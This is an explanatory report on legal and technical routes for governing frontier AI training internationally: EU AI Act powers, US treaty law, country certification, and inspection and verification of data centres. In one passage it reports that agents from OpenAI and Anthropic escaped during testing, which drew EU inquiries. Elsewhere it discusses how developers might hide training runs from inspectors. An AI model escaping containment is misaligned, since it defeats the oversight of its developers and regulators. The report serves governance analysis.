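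An AI licensing treaty without the United States would be in a worse position than the seabed regime. Other countries have an equal claim to the seabed because it lies outside American territory, but they would have no such claim to a data centre in Virginia. They could still refuse to buy or use a model trained without a licence, just as they can refuse to recognise title to the nodules.

### The European Commission's powers over AI companies

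The European Union already regulates American developers through access to its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes every frontier model on sale. According to the Commission, the rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is established. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce them, and its AI Office does most of the enforcement work.

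The AI Office usually begins by asking for documents and information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than thirty companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

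If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. *Article 92* lets the European Commission appoint outside experts and request access to a model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how far this access can go. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

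Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without waiting for a full investigation. It can do so if it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

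The Commission can enforce all these powers with fines. The maximum, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion. He gives a ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access, but the official text sets the same ceiling for all these offences. The company has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

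Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people by 2030.

### Why the EU can do this

The Commission can give orders to companies because the member states agreed to unusual treaties. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes an EU regulation binding and directly applicable in every member state, without needing a national law to carry it out. Article 114, the main legal basis of the AI Act, lets the EU make rules for its common market. Article 299 makes the Commission's fines on companies enforceable under the ordinary civil procedure of the country where the company has assets. National authorities may check only that the Commission's decision is authentic before they enforce it.

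National courts also had to accept this system. In *Van Gend en Loos*, a 1963 case about a Dutch customs duty, the Court of Justice held that the founding treaty gave rights directly to people and companies. A year later, in *Costa v ENEL*, it held that law stemming from the treaty prevails over conflicting national law. Courts across Europe have largely followed these rulings for decades, though several reserve the right to protect their own constitutions. A new AI organisation could copy the European treaty's wording, but American and Chinese courts have no tradition of following such rulings.

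### How the AI Act differs from a licence for training

Article 52 of the AI Act comes closest to a licence requirement for training. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, possibly before the training run has finished. The Commission can use the notice to prepare questions, but the developer does not have to wait for a response. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. An American company that trained a dangerous model and used it only in its American offices could probably stay outside the Act.

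The summer's escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are testing this limit, and in October the Commission asked both companies about them. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, perhaps on the theory that they had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

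Article 55 gives that theory some support, because it makes developers of the riskiest models assess dangers that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The exclusion for testing is still a serious obstacle, at least where the escaped model was not yet on the market. Even if the Commission wins, it will have punished a company after the fact, whereas a licensing body would have to judge the plans for a run in advance and could refuse to let it start.

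### Ratification in the United States and China

An international licence would most plausibly reach American and Chinese companies through their own governments, since neither country is likely to accept anything like EU law. Each government would first have to join the treaty.

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. In October 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty received 48 votes in favour and 51 against, short of the 67 it needed. Presidents also make many international agreements with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, or on their own authority. A president might try one of these methods for AI, but an agreement made on presidential authority alone could hardly create new penalties for developers.

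In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies them in accordance with its decision. The Standing Committee has about 170 members and follows the Communist Party's leadership, so the vote would be a formality once the leaders had decided to join. The constitution does not establish whether treaties apply directly in Chinese courts, and the answer varies by area of law. The government could easily issue rules that bind developers, but a foreign government that suspected China of secretly exempting a favoured company could not expect a Chinese court to intervene. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exclude models that developers do not offer to the public.

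Ratifying a treaty does not always bind private companies in the United States either. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that applied it to American companies until October 1998. In the meantime, the United States was a party but could not make its chemical industry submit the information the convention required.

### Medellín v. Texas

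The Supreme Court explained in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) why this gap matters. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for his part in the murder of two teenage girls in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they had not done so. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in *Avena* (2004) that American courts had to reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. President George W. Bush then told the state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

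The Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three. It agreed that the United States had a duty under international law to obey the *Avena* judgment. But it distinguished self-executing treaties, which American courts can apply directly, from treaties that have no effect in those courts until Congress passes a law. In Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise that the government would act later, not as an instruction to judges.

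The Court also relied on the veto. Article 94 lets a country that has won a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States can veto enforcement. The majority reasoned that when the president and the Senate accepted the Charter, they kept the option of not complying, and that they would have lost this option if American courts had to enforce judgments automatically. Bush's order also failed, because a president alone cannot turn a treaty of this kind into domestic law.

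Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought the majority had paid too much attention to the treaty's wording. Countries have very different rules on applying treaties in their courts, so negotiators seldom write a text that settles the matter for all of them. He would have looked at the treaty's subject and whether judges could readily apply it. Reviewing a criminal conviction would meet that test, since courts do it routinely. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, and the International Court later found that the United States had breached an order to keep him alive while it considered the case.

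### NRDC v. EPA

*Medellín* concerned a court judgment, but a licensing body would more often make administrative decisions, such as lowering a FLOP threshold or refusing a particular training run. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) involved decisions closer to these. The federal appeals court in Washington had to decide whether the parties to the Montreal Protocol could bind an American agency through decisions made after the United States ratified the treaty.

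From 2005, the protocol banned most production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, but allowed exemptions for critical uses. The parties decided how much American growers could have in 2005 and said that existing stocks should supply part of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to carry out this decision. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the rule allowed too much new production because the EPA took too little account of the stocks.

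The court ruled for the EPA because it held that the parties' decisions were international commitments, not American law, so a federal court could not enforce them. It did not decide whether the agency had followed them correctly. The judges reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. Both would raise serious constitutional questions, which the court avoided by finding that Congress had not meant to make the decisions law.

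The ruling was narrower than it may seem, because Congress had given one kind of later decision by the parties effect in American law. The Clean Air Act expressly requires the EPA to speed up its phase-out of a chemical if the parties agree on a faster schedule, including through the protocol's adjustment procedure. Congress had not done the same for decisions on the details of the exemptions.

### An order to stop a run on American soil

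Suppose the United States joins an AI treaty, and the new body orders a developer in Texas to stop an unlicensed run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If Congress has passed no law to implement the treaty, the developer can ignore the order. *Medellín* suggests that a promise to "ensure" compliance would not be enough for an American judge to enforce the order, and *NRDC* suggests that the order would not be law in the United States. The president could ask the company to stop, and might find another statute that helped, but the treaty alone would provide little power to force the company to comply. The United States would meanwhile breach international law by letting the run continue.

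An order from the Security Council would have much the same problem. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out Council sanctions by cutting economic relations and communications between the United States and a foreign country or its people. This would cover a ban on selling chips abroad, but it would not obviously cover an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas.

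Negotiators could try to avoid the result in *Medellín* by writing into the treaty that every party's courts must enforce the body's orders directly. But the Senate often responds to such wording by declaring the treaty not self-executing when it approves it. Negotiators would still face the constitutional doubts in *NRDC*, and a treaty cannot create crimes in the United States without a statute.

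The safer solution is for Congress to ban training above the threshold without a licence. The law could require an official, such as the secretary of commerce, to issue a stop order when the international body refuses or withdraws permission. A company that disobeyed the order would be breaking American law, and a federal judge could order it to shut down the training run. The law would also need to let inspectors apply for search warrants.

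Congress would have to choose how much freedom to leave the secretary. If the secretary had to follow every decision of the international body, a developer could argue that Congress had given lawmaking power to foreigners, the question the judges avoided in 2006. That argument would be weaker if the body refused a licence under clear rules already in the treaty than if it set a new threshold. If the secretary could overrule the body, the law would be safer in court, but the licence would depend on the secretary's agreement. A reasonable compromise might be to make the stop order automatic and let the secretary lift it only for published reasons.

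Congress could repeal even a good licensing law by an ordinary majority during a race with China. American courts apply a statute over an earlier treaty when the two conflict, so developers could then resume legally under domestic law, although the country would remain bound by the treaty until it withdrew. Some draft AI treaties would let an international body pause training, but that power would reach an American company only as long as Congress supported it.

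### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system that largely avoids these legal problems. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that met them, but would not license any company. To get a certificate, a country would have to adopt the standards as national law and show that it could enforce them.

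They sketch three licences that each country might have to require. A developer would need the first for any frontier model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that regulators would adjust over time. Training Llama 3.1 took almost forty times that much computation. Companies that train such models would need a second licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

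Members would enforce the certificates through trade. They would ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips to that country. In a basic version, each member would choose whether to adopt these restrictions. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a stronger version, in which a country would have to write the restrictions into its law before it could get a certificate. Punishing a violator usually takes a joint political effort, which governments tend to leave to others. Under the stronger version, punishment would be automatic, and governments would need a joint effort to prevent it.

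The system could start without a treaty because the organisation would need no legal power over anyone; each country would pass its own laws and control its own trade. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could begin and let trade draw in the rest. Relying on national law would also avoid the difficulties in *Medellín* and *NRDC*, since an American company would deal only with American law.

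Frontier states would probably also like certification because it would help protect their companies' secrets. International inspectors who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety might learn how to copy its methods. Under certification, American officials would examine American companies and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would cost less than building their own agency.

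Aviation offers some evidence that this can work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can restrict the airlines of countries that do not. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding new flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The proposal would be stricter than the underlying aviation treaty. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the treaty only requires a country that departs from a standard to notify the international organisation.

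### The objection that permission stays national

One objection is that nobody outside a country could stop it from licensing a dangerous training run. An international body might require every country to have a licensing agency, but the American agency would decide on American runs. It might approve a risky one because it feared losing to China, or because it trusted the company too much. The international body would judge the country's system as a whole and might not learn of the mistake until its next review. It could then withdraw the country's certificate, but the model would already exist.

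The aviation system has failed in this way. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees, and other countries largely relied on its judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA, which had the most information, waited two days longer. Foreign regulators could at least keep the 737 MAX out of their own airspace, but they could not keep out an AI system that escaped during training and attacked computers abroad.

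Trager and colleagues accept national control because they doubt that states with leading developers would let an international body examine them. That is probably right, and a weak system that the United States and China join may prevent more harm than a strong one that they reject. But trade restrictions would be weakest against those two countries. Few governments would want to give up American software or Chinese manufactured goods, and customs officers would struggle to tell whether an uncertified model had helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, a wider collapse could follow.

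Certification could keep its main advantages and still give the international organisation some say over individual training runs. National agencies might have to notify the organisation before licensing the very largest runs, and wait thirty days while it reviewed a summary of the safety plan. The organisation could publish an objection but could not refuse the licence. This would still not cover every frontier model, because the proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A government could therefore avoid the review by moving the project to its defence ministry.

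## Inspecting data centres and training runs

A limit on training is hard to enforce if the only evidence about a run comes from the company that carried it out. To check that evidence independently, international inspectors need to enter the data centre. They can lawfully do this only if the host state consents or the Security Council orders it to admit them. States have consented to inspections of nuclear plants, chemical factories and missile bases, but the terms have varied widely.

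### How the IAEA gets into a nuclear plant

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to see. The article covers only nuclear projects that the IAEA supplies and activities that states have asked it to safeguard, so inspectors need a separate agreement with each country, even if it is a member of the agency.

Most countries are bound by Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* quotes. It obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement negotiated with the IAEA. The five parties that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no such obligation, though they voluntarily let inspectors into some civilian plants. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the countries that most need inspecting. The Chemical Weapons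 Convention is a better model in this respect because its rules apply to all its parties. Its inspectors verified the destruction of the last declared American chemical weapons in July 2023.

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for these safeguards agreements, sets up a system much like a financial audit. The state records all its nuclear material and reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month. Inspectors compare the reports with the records and take their own measurements. On a routine inspection they may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. They must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others, although they can make some routine visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials with them.

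If the IAEA thinks it has not received enough information, it can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the agreed points. It must first consult the state, and it gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, they can go to arbitration. In an urgent case the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators, but the inspectors still cannot enter if the state refuses.

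Special inspections have been rare. Romania's new government asked for one itself in 1992, to clear up secret plutonium work under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. North Korea's case was different. In its first report, also in 1992, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. When the IAEA analysed samples, it found signs of several operations, which suggested that North Korea had separated more than it declared. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold waste from this work. Samples of that waste could have settled the question.

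On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. The Board looked at the photographs and called for access on 25 February. North Korea responded in March by giving notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors never got the access Blix had requested.

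### The Additional Protocol

According to the IAEA, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme and events in North Korea showed that the agency had to look for undeclared activities as well as declared ones. In May 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in any state that accepts it. More than 140 states now have such a protocol in force.

Inspectors can use the protocol to check that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or to resolve doubts about a state's declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. They must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) notes that the minimum falls to two hours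 if they are already visiting the site for another inspection. The short notice makes it much harder to move equipment or clean a building before they arrive.

### Iran in 2026

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods, the second ending in February 2021, and the IAEA has had no access under it since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran's basic safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, still binds it.

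In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear facilities, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but in November Iran declared the agreement terminated. Inspectors still visited almost all the undamaged facilities at least once before the end of February 2026, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

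New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped the inspections again. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant for three days in early June. France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in a statement that Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the next reporting period (UK Government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors visited Bushehr once more in September but had seen no other facility by mid-November. By then the Board had referred Iran to the Security Council.

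Iran told the IAEA in February that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It had practical reasons for concern, since bombed buildings are dangerous and more attacks followed, but its legal claim is weak. Under the model agreement, if unusual circumstances require more limits on access, the state and the IAEA must promptly arrange for inspectors to do their job within those limits. The agreement does not let the state end inspections, and the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances.

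Because it lost access, the IAEA cannot say where Iran's most sensitive material is. Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, not far below weapons grade. Satellite images later showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not tell from them what the vehicles were carrying. Satellite images of a data centre would similarly not show what the chips are computing.

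### A chemical weapons challenge inspection, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has a stronger procedure. Any party can request a challenge inspection at any place in another party's territory if it suspects a breach, and the host has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out in these steps:

1. The requesting state sends the OPCW the location and its reasons for suspecting a breach. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours in which it can stop the inspection.
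2. The OPCW notifies the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country's point of entry.
3. No more than 12 hours after they arrive, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It must take the inspectors to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival.
4. The two sides have up to 72 more hours to settle the exact boundary and the terms of access. The host must let the inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they reached the point of entry.
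5. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

Inside the site, the host can limit what inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, a practice called managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or have the inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

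Data centre inspections would need a different version of managed access. In a chemical plant, computers usually hold business information, and the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. If a data centre could log off its computers, inspectors could still count the chips but would learn almost nothing about the training run.

### Who can stop an inspection

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the host may take part in that decision. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection would need 30 votes in favour from a 51-member council within 96 hours of the request. China had wanted a two-thirds majority but agreed on 30 votes with the United States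 near the end of the negotiations in 1996.

These rules give very different results when most governments would rather not take sides. Suppose 15 members support an inspection, 10 oppose it and the rest abstain. Under the chemical convention it goes ahead, because blocking it takes 31 votes. Under the test-ban treaty it fails, because approving it takes 30. On AI, many governments would be reluctant to vote against either the United States or China, so an inspection would be much more likely to go ahead under the chemical convention's rule.

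The test-ban rule, which requires a positive vote before an inspection, offers more protection against harassment. A rival might request inspections to interrupt a company's work or learn its methods. Test-ban inspectors could also search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days or more, which helps explain why governments wanted the vote. But the chemical convention already lets its Council stop abusive requests and consider making the requesting state pay for them.

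No inspection can take place under the test-ban treaty until it enters into force, and no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in almost thirty years. A state that requests one may have to reveal intelligence. It also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, or a retaliatory request if they find something. Challenge inspections may still have deterred some violations, but there is no good way to measure that.

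Regular inspections don't require one state to accuse another of a breach. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 such inspections of the other's bases a year. The two countries carried out 328 between 2011 and March 2020, when they paused inspections because of the pandemic. An AI treaty could set a similar yearly quota and reserve challenge inspections for undeclared sites.

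### What can be learned from outside a data centre

Even a short notice period gives a developer time to hide software. The parameters of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, the developer could copy them elsewhere in just over a minute, then start a harmless task on the same chips. It could hardly remove 16,000 chips in the five days or so that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows between notice and entry. Short-notice visits therefore work well for checking hardware, but inspectors need records or instruments that were already in place to find out what the hardware has been used for.

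*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing follows the rules, and that the country has not used a large number of chips for undeclared computing. The second task includes finding secret data centres.

Foreign governments can start looking for data centres and training runs without the host country's permission. Satellites can photograph likely sites, and intelligence agencies can intercept messages or recruit informants. RAND's team treats satellite images and public information only as supplements to stronger methods.

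*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes focusing on tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A small number of governments could record where most advanced chips went, and exporting countries could share this information without the buyer's consent. Smuggling would leave gaps, though, and a country that made its own chips would have to allow monitoring of its factories.

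Employees can also report a violation to an international body without their government's permission. But they may face prison or worse if their government considers the information a state secret, so a treaty would need to require each party to protect them. RAND's team considers whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

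### What inspectors could check inside

Once they have a right of entry, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would learn how much computing a country could do, but not whether it had kept a particular training run below the limit.

For that, inspectors could use compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre could have done with the work it can explain. The most that could have gone into a hidden run is

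unexplained FLOP = chips × seconds × FLOP per second per chip × unexplained share of chip time

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each achieving 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the treaty limit is 10^26 FLOP, the operator must account for at least 68% of the chip time to rule out a violation. Over a full year it must account for about 92%, because a hidden run could use a smaller share of the chip time over a longer period. Several data centres can also share one run. If three of this size each left 30% of their chip time unexplained over the 90 days, each would pass on its own, but together they could have put 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP into a secret model. Inspectors therefore need to add up the unexplained time across a whole country, and ideally across its allies as well.

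Inspectors cannot rely on the operator's records alone, because the operator could describe a forbidden training run as serving customers. They could test the records by repeating part of the work. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors would choose one, run the declared code and data from that point, and see whether they got the next copy. They would have to do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Researchers also need better ways to detect code and data that a developer has designed to fool the test.

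Instruments on site could provide independent evidence. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work, and a power meter helps them estimate how hard the chips are running. Engineers could fit some versions of these instruments to existing equipment. Chipmakers could also build security features into new chips so that the chips keep a reliable log of what they have done. A state would have to accept these devices in advance, much as states agree with the IAEA on where it may put its seals and cameras. It would also want to check them for hidden spying equipment.

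Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to restrict the connections between chips. A data centre might divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry users' questions and the model's answers, which are short pieces of text. An ordinary large training run would be impractical, because the groups would have to repeatedly exchange corrections for billions of parameters. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. However, better methods for training across distant sites could weaken this limit by reducing how much data the groups need to exchange.

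The two reports broadly agree on which methods are ready, as the table shows.

| Method | What the host state must permit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Nothing | In use for other purposes, but may miss or misread AI work |
| Chip sales and export records | Nothing, if exporting states share them | Needs a tracking system |
| Chip counts and cameras | Entry to the site | Could begin now |
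| Staff interviews | Access to employees | Could begin with little preparation |
| Compute accounting with repeated work | Records, code and a trusted data centre | Needs research and new facilities |
| Network taps and power sensors | Installation and regular checks | Need design and testing |
| Security features in chips | Access to their logs, and perhaps new chips | Need research and stronger protection against tampering |

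Scher and Thiergart warned that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. In July 2025, RAND's team similarly expected that a determined state could get around the devices until researchers had made much more progress. Both teams were asking whether the methods would stop a government with large resources and a strong reason to cheat, but simpler methods might be enough to catch a company acting without its government's help.

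In the EU, the law on access is more advanced than the technology, and the Commission can already ask for a model's weights. But the Commission examines companies under EU law, which have a commercial reason to cooperate, rather than a foreign government hiding a military project.

### The risk of leaks

A leading developer might fear that inspectors would steal its model. Arms inspections give some reason to worry, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence. A spy could copy a model's parameters, the product of a very expensive training run, onto a small drive and take them away.

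The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the organisation limits each document to people who need it for their work. If a staff member leaks information, the director-general can punish them and waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, but in 1998 Congress let American companies claim compensation from the US government if inspectors disclosed their secrets.

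These rules would help protect a developer's business plans, but they are less reassuring for model weights. A court can put a price on the loss of one chemical process, and the company can sometimes recover from it, but it cannot retrieve a dangerous model once a foreign government or criminal group has a copy.

Inspections are safer when inspectors receive as little sensitive information as possible. Under nuclear safeguards, a state can already ask the IAEA to draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive process and measure what goes in and out. Data centre inspectors could similarly count the chips in a sealed hall and monitor its power and external connections without seeing the model. To test the model itself, they could use a protected part of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand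 an attack by a powerful state, so for now inspectors can best protect secrets by counting chips and monitoring power and connections.

### Getting through a private company's door

A government's consent does not always give inspectors the right to enter private premises. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that a federal safety inspector needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm whose owner had turned him away. The inspector could get one without evidence that the firm had broken the law, by showing that it had been chosen under a neutral inspection plan.

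Congress followed a similar approach in the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant by showing a judge that the site falls under the convention and was properly selected. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning evidence that makes a violation reasonably likely. Congress also requires the US government to notify the owner or operator in writing before IAEA inspectors can enter a site under the American version of the Additional Protocol, according to Counsel Stack.

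The convention allows such rules. A host must give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional limits on searches, but it may not use those limits to hide a violation. Officials also have a few days to find a judge while the two sides discuss access. But Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not contain. If Congress put the same exception in an AI law, a president could use it to keep inspectors out of almost any frontier developer.

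Congress could avoid many disputes over warrants by making inspections a condition of a data centre's licence. American nuclear power plants already have to admit federal inspectors on similar terms. But a secret data centre would have no licence. If its owner refused entry, the US government would have to show a judge probable cause, perhaps using intelligence that the state requesting the inspection did not want to reveal.

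## From a suspected breach to a sanction

Inspectors who find an illegal training run, or whom a government refuses entry, usually cannot stop the run themselves. They report to a board of governments, which decides whether the state has broken its obligations and may then ask the Security Council to act. The first UN sanctions on Iran came more than four years after the first public evidence of its secret nuclear programme.

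### How the IAEA reports a breach

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds the state in breach, it must call on the state to correct the breach and must report it to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute sets no deadline for the Board's report.

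The IAEA can also impose some penalties itself. The Board can cut off technical help and ask for the return of equipment the agency supplied, and the member states can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. These penalties would hardly affect a country that built its programme without the IAEA, as Iran did with equipment from A. Q. Khan's network. An AI agency's penalties would be just as weak against a country that already owned enough chips. Only the Security Council can impose an embargo that binds every state.

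### Iran, 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. By November 2003 the IAEA's director general had documented Iran's many failures to declare nuclear material and facilities. While France, Germany and Britain negotiated with Iran over suspending enrichment, the Board waited almost two more years to formally call these failures non-compliance. The vote on 24 September 2005 was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005).

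In that decision, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the IAEA Board found that Iran's conduct raised questions for the Security Council, but left the timing of its report for later. In Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006), American diplomats explained that the Board had held back in September and again in November to give Iran another chance at diplomacy. In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals at Natanz and resumed work on enrichment. The Board then voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Final Resolution*.

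| Date | Step | Days after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 0 |
| 4 February 2006 | Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 133 |
| 29 March 2006 | Council's president issues a statement calling on Iran to comply | 186 |
| 31 July 2006 | Council orders Iran to suspend enrichment (resolution 1696) | 310 |
| 23 December 2006 | Council imposes the first sanctions (resolution 1737) | 455 |

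Until the July order, Iran had no duty to stop enriching uranium, and the IAEA's Board had itself described the earlier suspension as voluntary and not legally binding. Iran also relied on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The Council issued the order under Article 40 of the UN Charter, which allows provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), Russia's ambassador accepted that this made the suspension mandatory. Iran's representative said the order violated international law, but the Carnegie Endowment's *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (2006) argued that the order undermined the legal basis of Iran's resistance. This seems right, because Charter duties take priority over duties under other treaties.

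The Council could use the same power to order a particular country to stop a training run, even if no AI treaty existed and the run was lawful when it began. It would first have to find a threat to the peace, and any permanent member could veto the order.

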